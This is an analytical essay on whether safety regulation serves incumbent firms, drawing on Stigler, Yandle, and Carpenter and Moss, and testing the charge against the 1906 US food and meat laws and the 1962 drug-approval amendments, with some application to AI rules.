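# Claims that safety campaigns serve incumbents, and what happened once the rules took effect

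## What the capture charge claims and how it can be tested

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on artificial intelligence, accused the AI company Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Regulatory capture happens when an industry turns a rule or agency that governs it away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. Opponents of safety rules often make this accusation against safety advocates, the people and groups who campaign for such rules on the ground that a product or technology is dangerous. They usually claim that the advocates exaggerate the danger, and that the rule will favour incumbents, the firms already in the market, because they can afford to comply and newcomers cannot. This accusation combines claims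 about money, motives and market effects, and people often offer evidence for one of them as though it supported the others.

### The theory behind the charge

People suspected that regulation could serve the regulated industry before there was a theory of capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer soon to become US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because he thought the railroads could turn the new commission to their own use. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) points out that writers have quoted this letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the commission, although it shows only that one interested observer expected them to.

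In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler turned the suspicion into a general theory in *The theory of economic regulation*. Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The state can coerce, which no firm can, and an industry can ask it for four things: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), and fixed prices. Cash is usually not the best of these, because new firms enter to claim a share of it. Stigler's example was the American quota on oil imports, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. By Stigler's figures, the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash equally attractive if existing refiners had not had to share it with every new one. Stigler therefore expected any industry with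 enough political power to seek control of entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American airlines, had not let in one new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938.

Stigler thought that a direct and informed vote would have thrown out the oil quotas. But voting on single issues takes far too much time and effort, so citizens give representatives wide discretion to decide for them. Small organised groups can then get what they want from those representatives.

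Stigler's own evidence is more mixed than that famous claim. Stigler compared weight limits on four-wheel trucks across the 48 states in the early 1930s and found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where railroads ran the long hauls on which trucks threatened them least, and where the roads were good. That pattern reflects the interests of railroads and farmers as well as an ordinary public concern for the highways. The oil quotas favoured small refiners. The smallest received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 percent. Stigler attributed this to small firms having more influence in politics than in the market. A fiftieth-anniversary assessment in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first weakness of Stigler's article. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase "regulatory capture"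 never appears in Stigler's article.

Stigler explained why an industry would want to keep outsiders out. It is less obvious why a firm would welcome a rule that costs it money. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) shows how a firm can profit by backing a measure that burdens its competitors more than itself. The rivals cut their output, the market price rises, and the firm earns more at once, even if every rival survives. In the older account of predation, by contrast, a large firm cuts its prices and loses money until its rivals fail. A mandatory product standard can raise rivals' costs at almost no cost to the dominant firm. An industry-wide wage agreement can also raise them, if the small producers rely on labour and the large ones on machines.

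The model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. The dominant firm chooses its output *x* and the severity *a* of the burden to maximise *px* − *C*(*x*, *a*), where *p* is the price and *C* its own cost. It can sell only what the fringe leaves over, so *x* = *D*(*p*) − *S*(*p*, *a*), where *D* is market demand and *S* is the fringe's supply. The burden is sure to raise the firm's profit if, at its original output, the price it can charge rises by more than its average cost. As an invented example, suppose a firm sells 100 million units, and a rule adds 10 cents to its cost per unit and a dollar to its rivals'. If the price then rises by 30 cents, the firm earns an extra 20 cents a unit, or $20 million. If buyers can easily do without the product and the price rises by only 5 cents, the firm's profit falls by about $5 million, although the rule still hurts its rivals more.

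Neither theory deals much with people who sincerely want the rule. As a government economist reviewing costly regulations in the 1970s, Bruce Yandle found that people in the regulated industries did not always oppose the rules, and that some were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of them. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle explained this by analogy with laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists support such laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they sell liquor illegally while the legal sellers are shut. "Bootleggers and Baptists" became the standard name for a coalition in which one party makes the moral case for a rule and another profits from it.

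Sixteen years later, Yandle added in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that bootleggers care about the details of a rule, which is probably the most useful point for anyone testing an accusation. They will back a ban on Sunday sales but would never back a ban on Sunday drinking. Yandle's best example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which made every new coal-fired power plant install scrubbers, costly equipment for cleaning exhaust gases, even if the plant burned clean coal. Interests tied to high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States celebrated, as did most environmental groups. A plain limit on emissions would have let a plant comply by buying cleaner western coal. The case for cleaner air could therefore be sound even if one clause of the law favoured a particular group.

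### Three charges that people run together

The capture charge against safety advocates takes three forms. The funding charge is that firms that would gain from the rule pay or direct the advocates. The alliance charge is that such firms are using sincere advocates. The effect charge is that the rule will protect incumbents, whatever anyone intended.

In Yandle's theory, the bootleggers spend some of their expected profits on politics, but none of that money has to reach a Baptist. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, has made a nearly pure version of the alliance charge about AI. It calls many safety advocates "undoubtedly sincere" and thinks it unfair to accuse them of trying to capture regulators, but argues that the result is the same as if the industry had lobbied for the laws itself. Dickinson (2026) makes the effect charge in *Law Proofing the Future*,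 arguing that laws written for a particular new technology tend to entrench incumbents. Supporters of regulation make the same point. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which proposes a system of AI oversight, warns that heavy compliance costs can unintentionally entrench large laboratories, because only they can afford to comply.

Each charge can be true while the others are false, as variations on the Sunday closing law show. If bootleggers lobbied for the law behind the churches' moral case but never gave a church money, the funding charge fails and the alliance charge may still hold. If a preacher took money to say what he did not believe, the funding charge would hold but the alliance charge, which presumes sincerity, would not. If the bootleggers backed the law and the sheriff then shut them down along with the saloons, they had the motive and perhaps made the payments, but the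 law did not protect them. If there were no bootleggers when the law passed, and a few large hotels with an exemption for their guests picked up the Sunday trade, the law would protect incumbents even though nobody planned it.

The fact that a company profits from a rule doesn't show whether the harm the rule addresses is real. To protect the northern spotted owl, court decisions and regulations in the early 1990s closed millions of acres of federal forest in the Pacific Northwest to loggers. Lumber prices rose, and Yandle reports that the timber company Weyerhaeuser, which had its own land to log, earned $86.6 million in one quarter, up 81 percent on the year before. The profit is decent evidence that the restrictions helped a large landowner, but not evidence about whether the owls needed protection. The R Street Institute likewise presents its argument about AI as valid whatever the actual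 size of the risks. Philip Wallach, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, thinks much of the charge's appeal is that accusers don't have to show that a policy is bad, because they can dismiss anyone who defends it as a tool of special interests.

Conversely, a real danger does not refute the effect charge, though safety advocates sometimes forget this. Sam Peltzman, an economist who extended Stigler's theory, holds that rules that improve health or safety on balance can still damage competition, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). One of its examples is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which aimed to make American banks safer but imposed administrative costs that led many smaller banks to leave the business.

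### What it takes to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss complain that people diagnose capture far too easily, and they set out what a proper diagnosis needs. An accuser should describe the public interest specifically enough that someone else could show the description is wrong, and then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. There must also be evidence that the industry acted with the intention of causing that shift, and that its efforts were effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

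Showing that an industry benefits from a rule is far from enough to prove capture. Every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners will always find some, and the economist Roger Noll had pointed out that this risks tautology. The industry may benefit by coincidence or mistake, or as a by-product of a rule that serves the public well. Showing motive isn't enough either, since nearly every firm has a motive to shape the rules that govern it in its favor. Stigler had recommended deducing a law's true purpose from its actual effects, an inference that Carpenter and Moss reject.

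They apply their standard to a claim by the economist W. Kip Viscusi about federal limits on cotton dust in the workplace. Once the large firms had paid to comply, they stopped asking for changes, and Viscusi inferred that they valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. He may be right, but rules also survive through inertia, because American institutions make any policy hard to change, or because the public likes them. The capture charge looks weaker still in the case of the Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to widen the broadcast band, which was for years a standard example of broadcasters shutting out competition. According to Wallach's summary, Moss and a co-author, Jonathan Decker, found in the historical record that the broadcasters were split and that some of them gave the strongest support for widening the band. The opponents included engineers worried about interference,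 manufacturers worried that existing sets would become obsolete, and amateurs who wanted the frequencies for themselves.

Defining the public interest is the hardest part. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the purposes that Congress has written into statutes, so that capture means industry pushing an agency away from those purposes. This works for an agency with an old mandate, but it doesn't help much when the complaint is that industry shaped the statute itself, as it usually is with new safety laws. Carpenter also warns that inefficiency alone doesn't show that a rule is the product of capture.

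Proof of capture does not necessarily justify repealing a rule. Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule or an entirely new one, from weak capture, where industry influence has reduced a rule's benefits without eliminating them. They suspect that weak capture is common.

Wallach objects that the standard is so demanding that perhaps no case meets it without controversy. Carpenter and Moss partly concede this. The closest case they can find is the Civil Aeronautics Board, and even there they think that proof of the industry's causal role remains elusive. The objection has force because failing a test that almost nothing passes is not very informative. The standard is still useful for identifying what an argument is missing. An accuser who has shown that a firm stood to gain, and did gain, has yet to show that the public lost or that the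 firm caused it. The effect charge alone is not a claim of capture under this definition, since it does not involve intent, and it has to be proved with evidence from the market.

Carpenter and Moss also describe a kind of capture that most people who make the accusation ignore, in which industry gets rules loosened, left unenforced or never made. They call this "corrosive" capture, and they believe that most of the alarm about capture in recent decades has concerned it. One of their examples is a series of rulings in the 1990s and early 2000s in which federal bank regulators exempted the banks they supervised from state mortgage laws. They also argue that industries are likely to find it easier to campaign for weaker rules than for entry barriers, because every firm can unite behind lower costs, while an entry barrier would help some firms and hurt others.

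The usual capture accusation treats a safety rule as a sign of industry influence and the rule's opponents as defenders of competition. With weakening capture, the sign is a missing or diluted rule, and it is the opponents whose funding and motives need examining. A company that lobbies against a safety bill while calling the bill's supporters captured therefore raises the same question about its own influence. Weakening capture requires the same proof, and a company can oppose a rule out of self-interest and still be right that the rule is bad. Wallach distrusts the whole extension. He argues that the older theorists would not have recognised a failure to regulate as capture, and he suspects Carpenter and Moss of refitting an accusation that once served deregulation so that it will serve regulation. He may be right about their purposes, but it would be odd to count an industry's influence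 only when the industry gets more rules.

### What a fixed cost does to large and small firms

The effect charge usually rests on fixed compliance costs, which are costs of obeying a rule that stay the same however much a firm sells. A hypothetical rule that costs every firm in a market $2 million a year in staff, audits and reports would consume 20 percent of revenue at a firm with $10 million in sales, but 0.02 percent at a firm with $10 billion. Few small firms could survive such a cost, and it would hardly affect the large one.

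The large firm does not necessarily gain. A fixed cost does not change the cost of making one more unit, so surviving rivals have no reason to cut their output, and the price does not rise as it does in Salop and Scheffman's main case. Hviid and Olczak's *Raising rivals' fixed costs* observes that most of the early theory dealt with variable costs. With a fixed cost, the large firm gains only if rivals close or never open. If ten of the $10 million firms close, prices stay the same, and the large firm makes ten cents of profit on each dollar of sales, it must pick up a fifth of the $100 million in sales they leave behind to recover its own $2 million. It would gain more from the loss of a small firm that would one day have become a serious competitor, but nobody can observe how such a firm would have grown.

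Legislators often respond with a size threshold, a level of revenue, spending or computing power below which the rule does not apply. If the invented rule starts at $100 million of revenue, the burden looks like this:

| Annual revenue | Share of revenue, no threshold | Share of revenue, threshold at $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% | 0% |
| $99 million | 2.02% | 0% |
| $101 million | 1.98% | 1.98% |
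| $10 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

The threshold exempts the smallest firm completely, so a newcomer can start up without paying anything. This refutes the crudest version of the effect charge. But a firm that grows past the threshold takes on the whole cost at once. At a 10% profit margin before the cost, a firm with revenue of $99 million makes $9.9 million. At $101 million it makes $10.1 million less the $2 million cost, or $8.1 million, and its profit does not return to $9.9 million until its revenue reaches $119 million. A firm near the threshold therefore has a reason to stay small or to sell itself to a company already above it. Phasing in the cost would reduce the jump, and *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* includes a similar proposal, with requirements that rise in proportion to the capability of the AI system. Any exemption also means the rule does not cover whatever danger the exempt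 firms pose.

A fixed threshold also covers more models as the technology advances. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that a threshold covering only frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, will before long cover a much wider range of models, and eventually smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Pre-market approval, which requires a regulator's permission before selling or operating, is harder on newcomers than any of these percentages suggest, because a new firm may have no revenue at all while it waits.

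### Four questions for every case

We ask the same four questions about each case, from the food laws of 1906 to the AI laws now in force, to avoid confusing one charge with another.

- Who backed the rule? The answer bears on the funding and alliance charges, and incumbents' opposition counts as much as their support.
- Whom did it bind? Yandle's advice about details applies here, especially to exemptions and to easier terms for existing producers.
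- What happened to entry and market shares after it took effect?
- What happened to the harm that the rule was supposed to reduce?

Letters, payments, testimony and the text of a law can provide strong evidence of who backed it and whom it bound. A rule's effects on entry and harm are harder to establish, because comparing the years before and after it took effect cannot separate its effects from those of everything else that changed. Suppose a market has 100 producers when a rule takes effect and 80 five years later. If a similar market without the rule went from 100 to 85 over the same period, the rule accounts for about five of the twenty departures, though the true number could be higher or lower if the markets differed in other ways.

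It is also hard to tell whether a rule reduced harm. Wallach, discussing the research, notes that new mine safety laws in the United States generally follow accidents that make the news. The year after an unusually bad one is likely to be better whether or not a law passes. Firms may also change their products before a rule takes effect, so the earlier figures already reflect some of its effects. A rule that requires firms to report injuries can increase the number recorded even if fewer people are hurt. A result that pleases the industry also doesn't establish who was responsible for it. Carpenter (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, warns that a correlation between policy and an industry's wishes may mean only that the public's interest and the industry's coincided.

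Better evidence comes from comparing places that adopted a rule with places that did not, or firms just above a threshold with firms just below it. Records of people trying to enter a market also help. Stigler observed that the number of licensed interstate trucking firms in the United States fell for decades while the freight they carried grew enormously. Mergers could have explained the decline on its own, but more than 5,000 applications for new certificates arrived every year, so many people wanted to enter the market. Comparisons between states are less decisive than they look, because it can be hard to tell which factor caused the other. Stigler admitted that this was true of truck weight limits, since good roads may have led a state to allow heavy trucks, or the usefulness of heavy trucks may have led it to build good roads.

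## The 1906 food and meat laws: Harvey Wiley, whiskey distillers and the big packers

President Theodore Roosevelt signed the Pure Food and Drug Act and the Meat Inspection Act on the same day, June 30, 1906. Historians commonly treated the two laws as a victory of reformers over industry until Gabriel Kolko, in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963), argued that most food makers had supported the food law and that the biggest meat packers had wanted the meat law. Opponents of the food bill had questioned the campaign's motives long before Kolko, and by 1903 they were saying that the whole campaign was a scheme to enlarge the power of one government chemist.

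That chemist was Harvey Wiley, who joined the US Department of Agriculture in 1883 as an expert on sugar. He became its chief chemist, in charge of the Bureau of Chemistry, which later became the Food and Drug Administration. In the early 1900s he fed preservatives to department employees, known as the "poison squad", to see how the chemicals affected digestion. The trials attracted wide attention, and Wiley spoke regularly about adulterated food at women's clubs.

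The evidence that such food was making people ill was thin, according to Law and Libecap's *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (2006). Physicians and scientists who testified to Congress disagreed about preservatives such as borax, and there was little sign of widespread poisoning. The evidence of cheating was much stronger, as chemists kept finding watered milk, butter mixed with margarine, and cottonseed oil in "pure leaf lard".

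The food law, which took effect on January 1, 1907, banned adulterated or misbranded food and drugs from interstate trade and counted drinks as food. Sellers did not need prior approval, though drug makers later would. The law set no standards for individual products, so officials had to decide what a name like "whiskey" covered.

### The case that Wiley worked for the straight distillers

Makers of straight whiskey distilled it once and aged it for years in charred oak barrels. Rectifiers took spirit with most of its flavour removed, coloured it with burnt sugar, and often blended it with some straight whiskey. Their product could be ready in days and was much cheaper. A law that reserved the word "whiskey" for the straight kind would have been worth a great deal to its distillers.

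In *Wiley and the Whiskey Industry*, High and Coppin (1988) read Wiley's letters from 1904 to 1906 and found that the straight distillers supported his bill and the rectifiers opposed it. They argue that both sides invoked the consumer mainly for rhetoric. Their later book, *The Politics of Purity*, describes Wiley as secretly allied with firms that would benefit from regulation, and adds that the law would help him build up his bureau. The historian James Harvey Young also wrote that Wiley "leagued with the distillers" against the blenders.

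According to The Daily Beast's *How Upton Sinclair's The Jungle Kickstarted American Food Protection Laws*, straight distillers secretly helped pay for a pure-food exhibit in St. Louis, and the blenders were outraged when they found out. The funding charge is therefore true of the exhibit, but this doesn't show that distillers paid Wiley or told him what to think. According to the same account, Wiley suggested concessions to the rectifiers in January 1905 to get the bill through the Senate, but its sponsor, Weldon Heyburn, refused to make them. An agent of the straight distillers would be unlikely to have offered to bargain over the part of the bill they cared about most.

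Whiskey was only one of many trades with an interest in the law. Large firms that sold across state lines wanted a single national rule, and a Chicago wholesaler complained to Congress of needing "a lawyer for each State". But rivalry between producers had mostly stopped laws from passing, which complicates any simple account of industry capturing the law. Makers of cottonseed oil, which went into cheap lard, killed one food bill in the House after it passed the Senate in 1892. By 1900 any wording would offend one of two camps of baking-powder makers. A single trade did get its way with the federal margarine law of 1886, and the favoritism was more obvious. Dairy farmers had sought the law, which taxed every pound of margarine and charged each manufacturer $600 a year.

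Law and Libecap tried to separate the influences by analysing two Senate votes. In March 1903, 32 percent of senators voted to take up a bill much like the eventual law, and in February 1906, 71 percent voted for the law itself. Other things being equal, a senator from one of the four states that made straight whiskey was about 42 percentage points more likely to vote yes in 1903, and one from the three blending states was 13 points less likely. The local strength of the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, used as a proxy for organised consumer reform, made no clear difference. In 1906 the straight-whiskey effect was still 39 points, but the blenders' resistance was no longer detectable and the temperance union's strength was now a significant predictor.

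In between, the journalist Samuel Hopkins Adams had exposed the alcohol and opiates in patent medicines, the unregulated remedies that filled newspaper advertising. Law and Libecap conclude that producers, consumers and the press all mattered, and that the press broke the deadlock. That seems right about the timing, because straight-whiskey states favoured the bill just as strongly in 1903, when it failed.

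The statistics are weaker than they look. With only four straight-whiskey states, the effect of anything else those states had in common would be mistaken for the influence of whiskey. Kolko gives the 1906 tally as 63 to 4, so most of the senators who did not vote yes must have been absent, and the 1906 estimates may reflect attendance as much as opposition.

Industry groups also tried to weaken the legislation. Patent-medicine makers lobbied against including their products, and so did newspapers that depended on their advertising. According to The Daily Beast, the National Food Manufacturers Association pushed a rival bill that allowed preservatives, excluded the Bureau of Chemistry's reports and moved enforcement to a friendlier department. This attempt at capture, aimed at weakening regulation, gets much less attention than Wiley's friendship with the distillers.

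### What the distillers got

For almost three years the straight distillers got nearly everything they wanted. Wiley took his definition of whiskey from the US Pharmacopoeia, which excluded blended and rectified products, according to Bourbon Veach's *Harvey W. Wiley* (2025). Attorney General Charles Bonaparte largely agreed with him in April 1907. The revenue authorities then reserved the name "whiskey" for straight whiskey and ordered producers to brand several other grain spirits "imitation whisky". The Kentucky distiller E. H. Taylor Jr. campaigned until the end of 1909 to keep Wiley's ruling in force (Bourbon Veach, *E. H. Taylor, Jr. and Bottled in Bond Whiskey*, 2023).

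The rectifiers' side petitioned the new president, William Howard Taft, who reopened the question. Bonaparte had relied on a dictionary or encyclopedia and heard no evidence from the trade. Taft read all of the more than 1,200 printed pages that the new hearing produced. Taft (1909), in *Decision on the Meaning of the Term "Whisky"*, ruled that for a century the word had covered any drinkable spirit distilled from grain. Whiskey made from neutral spirit, the most highly purified kind, had accounted for perhaps 75 percent of sales for thirty years. Both groups were well established by 1906, although Law and Libecap call the straight distillers the incumbents. By Taft's account, the straight distillers' method of ageing in charred oak was newer than colouring with burnt sugar.

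Taft also rejected the health argument. Straight whiskey contained more fusel oil, a poisonous by-product of distilling, than rectified whiskey did, though probably too little to do harm. But sellers often branded spirit that was a few days old as bourbon or rye, and Taft called the trade "disgracefully full of frauds". He required accurate labels. Straight distillers could write "straight whisky" and "aged in the wood", while rectifiers could keep the word "whisky" but had to add "made from neutral spirits" or whatever else applied. According to GoBourbon's *The Taft Decision*, the straight distillers thought this did not go far enough and the rectifiers thought it went too far.

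The straight distillers therefore lost their exclusive right to the name but kept protection against impostors. That protection was valuable to them, and it was also what the law was supposed to provide. Drinkers could now find aged whiskey if they wanted it and could still buy the cheap kind. The earlier order had gone well beyond preventing deception. It is the best evidence in this case for the charge that the rules had the effect of favoring incumbents, but it was overturned after a hearing at which the other side could present evidence.

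Wiley's position had weakened before Taft ruled. In January 1908 Roosevelt set up a board of scientists to review disputed findings and put Ira Remsen, the discoverer of saccharin, in charge. Wiley had suggested that saccharin, which Roosevelt took in his coffee, was dangerous. Wiley resigned in 1912 (Law and Libecap say 1911) and went to run the laboratories of *Good Housekeeping* magazine. Bourbon Veach attributes the resignation to anger over Taft's decision, but Wiley left about two years after it, so anger was probably not the only reason.

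Law and Libecap accept, on Coppin and High's evidence, that Wiley had enforced the law in favour of straight whiskey and of food makers that avoided preservatives. But those firms' ally was Wiley himself, and they never controlled the bureau. His successors were mostly career officials with no close ties to industry, and the favoured firms did not get the lasting relief from competition they had expected. The bureau put few restrictions on entry. Its technical advice improved many foods, and most of the firms that gained from this had not lobbied for the law.

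Consumers fared worst in the market for patent medicines, which had angered them most. The bureau found it hard to win in court, an amendment of 1912 required it to prove that a medicine maker intended fraud, and patent medicines stayed largely uncontrolled. Few scholars have measured the law's effect on food and drug markets, so these are judgements from the history of enforcement, not estimates of what would have happened without the law.

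### Who wanted federal meat inspection

Kolko begins his argument about meat with exports. European governments banned American pork from 1879 onward, citing disease, and the large Chicago packers lost major markets. Congress responded in 1891 by requiring inspection of animals for export and for much of the trade between states. Six European countries lifted their bans within two years. By 1904 federal inspectors covered 73 percent of the big packers' slaughter but missed most small packers, who therefore avoided losses from condemned carcasses. Kolko concludes that the big packers wanted inspection extended in 1906 so that their smaller competitors would face it too.

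The packers' smaller rivals also wanted government action, because refrigerated railcars let the Chicago firms undersell eastern butchers. Libecap (1992), in *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection and Antitrust*, ties the 1891 inspection law to the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, and traces both partly to fear of the Chicago packers among local slaughterhouses and the farmers who sold them livestock. Libecap also found no evidence of a major health problem from beef at the time, according to a passage quoted by FEE, a free-market foundation. On this account, the established butchers used a health scare against cheaper newcomers. The newcomers supported the same law because it would reopen European markets, so a group's support for the law doesn't show that it was trying to shut out the other.

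Upton Sinclair, whose novel *The Jungle* caused the uproar of 1906, was sure that inspection served the packers. In the novel, he wrote that the packers had asked for the government inspectors, who only had the authority to keep diseased meat from leaving the state. That year he also wrote, in a passage Kolko quotes, that the public paid for inspection "for the benefit of the packers". He joked bitterly that inspectors sifted out the tainted meat so that Americans could eat it. But he favoured a stricter law and city-owned slaughterhouses, and in a letter held by DocsTeach he advised Roosevelt to send inspectors disguised as workmen.

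Senator Albert Beveridge's bill, which the Senate passed on May 25, 1906, extended inspection, set sanitary rules, made the packers pay for the inspectors and required dates on canned meat. The packers objected to paying and to the dates. Thomas Wilson, who represented them at the House hearings, said they had always favoured more inspection. *Playing the Defense* (Newman, 2024) reports that he had no objection to any number of inspectors, "provided we do not have to pay for them". He also complained that small firms enjoyed "a tremendous advantage" because nobody condemned their meat. In the House, congressmen friendly to the packers rewrote the bill so that the Treasury would pay for inspection and cans would carry no dates. The appropriation was $3 million, compared with a previous peak of $800,000.

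Kolko treats this as a quarrel over details among people who agreed on the principle. Newman, who is also hostile to the law, disagrees. He thinks the packers fought a threatening bill and accepted inspection only once they had changed the terms, and he finds no point at which they sought a government-enforced cartel. In Klein's article for History.com, the writer Deborah Blum similarly says that the packers came to accept regulation after they lost contracts because of the scandal. Newman's account fits the sequence of events better. Kolko is right that the packers valued the government's stamp, but they already had it, and Beveridge was proposing to make them pay for it.

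The packers' demonstrable gains were a subsidy and the removal of a rule that would have let shoppers see how old a can was. Removing the rule is an example of capture that weakens regulation, although accounts of the 1906 law as a plot against small firms seldom describe it that way.

### What inspection added to the packers' power

The law applied to packers who sold across state lines or abroad, but not to those who sold only within one state. It had no size threshold, but the department could decide that a plant was too small to justify an inspector and then order it to stop its interstate business. For those firms, inspection worked like a pre-market approval they could not get. Small packers that did get an inspector often had to rebuild or buy separate machinery, a fixed cost that the modern Chicago plants largely avoided.

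Newman reports that the number of interstate packers fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910. That would be a very large effect, but Kolko reports that the number of packing companies rose 52 percent between 1899 and 1909. Both figures could be correct if many small packers stopped selling across state lines, or if most of the growth came before 1906. Neither figure has a comparison group. Newman also notes that Armour's profits rose from 6 percent of its net worth in 1906 to more than 9 percent in 1910, but *The Jungle* cut meat sales in 1906, so almost any later year would look better.

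The big packers were powerful long before 1906. The available measures of their share cover different things, and the group itself varied from three firms to five or more:

| Year | What the share measures | Big packers' share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1890 | Cattle slaughtered in Chicago | 89% | Newman |
| About 1904 | Beef in the whole country | 45–50% | Newman |
| 1908 | Federally inspected slaughter | 60% | Newman |
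| 1919 | Federally inspected slaughter | 69% | Newman |
| 1929 | Federally inspected slaughter | 58% | Newman |

Only the last three rows are comparable, and they begin after the law took effect. The rise to 1919 coincided with enormous wartime orders from Europe. By 1929, with inspection still in place, the share had fallen below its 1908 level. Newman attributes this decline to refrigerated trucks, which let packers slaughter closer to the farms, and to grocery chains that bought directly from small firms. An antitrust settlement in 1920 may have contributed. If inspection hindered competitors, it did not hinder them much once the technology changed.

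The Federal Trade Commission found that the five largest packers killed about 70 percent of the livestock in interstate trade, including 82.2 percent of the cattle in 1916, according to an extract held by the National Library of New Zealand. American charges reprinted in the same collection attribute this dominance to the packers' control of the stockyards, where they could grant exclusive privileges to favoured companies and hamper new plants. Swift & Company disputed the commission's findings and, in a reply kept by Distant Reader, accused it of leaving out letters and telegrams that contradicted its case. Even if the commission was right, owning stockyards would have given the packers this power without the 1906 law, so their market share is not clear evidence of the effect of meat inspection, though people sometimes read it that way.

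The stamp did not bring back the export trade either. Meat exports fell from $115 million in 1906 to $68 million in 1914, although a partner of J. P. Morgan had expected the stamp to be "of very great advantage" abroad. Newman blames the decline on *The Jungle*. Consumers probably got better meat. Newman, who thinks the law was a bad bargain, concedes that federal regulation improved quality, but cites an industry estimate that it added three to five cents a pound to the price. It is much harder to say how much illness the law prevented, partly because federal law still covered only 68 percent of the country's meat output in 1944.

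## Drug review in the United States since 1962

Under the 1906 law, a company could sell a new drug without anyone's approval. Congress changed that in 1938, after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred people. The new law required companies to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a drug was safe before they sold it. The agency had 60 days to object, which it could extend to 180, and if it did nothing the company could go ahead. In 1962 Congress removed the time limit and required proof that the drug worked. From then on, companies could not sell a new drug until the FDA approved it, and some people now propose this system as a model for AI. Over the following decades, several economists concluded that it had protected large drug companies from smaller ones.

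### How an inquiry into prices became a law about proof

The campaign for the 1962 law began as an attack on incumbents. In 1959 the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, under Estes Kefauver of Tennessee, opened hearings on the drug industry. According to Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), a major theme of the hearings was that companies were selling many new drugs of doubtful value at unusually high prices. A company could patent a slight variation on an existing drug and promote it heavily to doctors, who did not pay for what they prescribed. A former medical director of a drug company told the subcommittee the trouble with drug firms was that "they market so many of their failures". He said the company had two new products ready by the time doctors caught on.

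Kefauver's original bill dealt with prices directly. It would have required companies to license their drug patents to competitors after three years and restricted patents on minor variations. Congress dropped both provisions. Peltzman doubts that even the rules on effectiveness would have passed without the thalidomide disaster.

Thalidomide was a sedative, sold widely in Europe, that caused severe deformities in babies whose mothers took it during pregnancy. It never went on sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who reviewed the application, refused to clear it without better evidence of safety. The 1938 law gave her the power to refuse, but it hardly regulated experimental use, and the manufacturer had given the drug to American doctors for that purpose. The news from Europe in 1961 and 1962 made this distribution look reckless.

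The 1962 amendments required a company to show that its drug had the claimed effects and to submit its plans for human trials, which the FDA could change or stop. They also restricted what the company could say in advertisements. The trial rules were a response to thalidomide. The effectiveness requirement addressed Kefauver's older complaint about wasted money, and economists have directed most of their criticism at it.

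The law did not exempt small companies. Much of the cost of a trial is the same however well the drug sells, so the trial requirement was largely a fixed cost for each new drug. Drugs already on the market had easier terms, since companies could keep selling them while the National Academy of Sciences reviewed whether they worked.

The charge that incumbents fund or ally with safety campaigners is hard to fit to this history, because the law's chief sponsor was also the large companies' chief critic in the Senate. The change that most plainly suited those companies was the removal of patent provisions that would have let competitors in. If their lobbying brought that about, it was capture that weakened the bill.

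The claim that the law protected incumbents came mainly from economists, a decade or more after the law passed, and concerned its effects. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), Peltzman's findings included reduced competition among drugs, and Milton Friedman publicised them in a 1973 *Newsweek* column. A 1977 essay in the archive of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, describes policymakers' reception of such studies as "exceedingly chilly".

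### Peltzman's estimate of what the law cost

Peltzman counted new chemical entities, which are drugs whose active ingredient nobody has sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many there would have been without the law, he assumed that the industry wants a certain number of drugs on the market, depending on how large that market is, and that each year it closes part of the gap between that number and the drugs it already has:

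*n*ₜ = *a* + *bX*ₜ₋₂ + *cP*ₜ₋₂ − *kN*ₜ₋₁

Here *n* is the number of new chemical entities in a year, *X* measures prescriptions sold, *P* measures spending on doctors' services, and *N* is the number of chemical entities already introduced. Fitted to the years 1948 to 1962, the equation accounted for 80 percent of the variation in *n* and implied that companies closed about two-thirds of the gap each year. For the years after 1962, it predicted about 41 new drugs a year. The actual number was 25 lower, and Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the amendments.

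An obvious objection is that new chemical entities had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman replied that his equation explains nearly all of that fall and predicts a recovery, which never came. His answer is reasonable, but it relies on fifteen annual observations and assumes that nothing else about drug research changed in 1962. A comparison with Britain gives him some support. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

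A fall in the number of drugs would do no harm if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if salesmen had been fooling doctors before 1962, doctors would have found out and stopped prescribing the bad drugs. He found that the new drugs of 1960–62 averaged 8.3 percent of prescriptions in their categories both one year and four years after launch. From this and a small fall in price, he estimated that buyers wasted $0.4 million on a year's new drugs in their first year, compared with $43 million in real benefit. Overall, he estimated that the law's net cost equaled a tax of 5 to 10 percent on the $5 billion that Americans then spent each year on prescription drugs.

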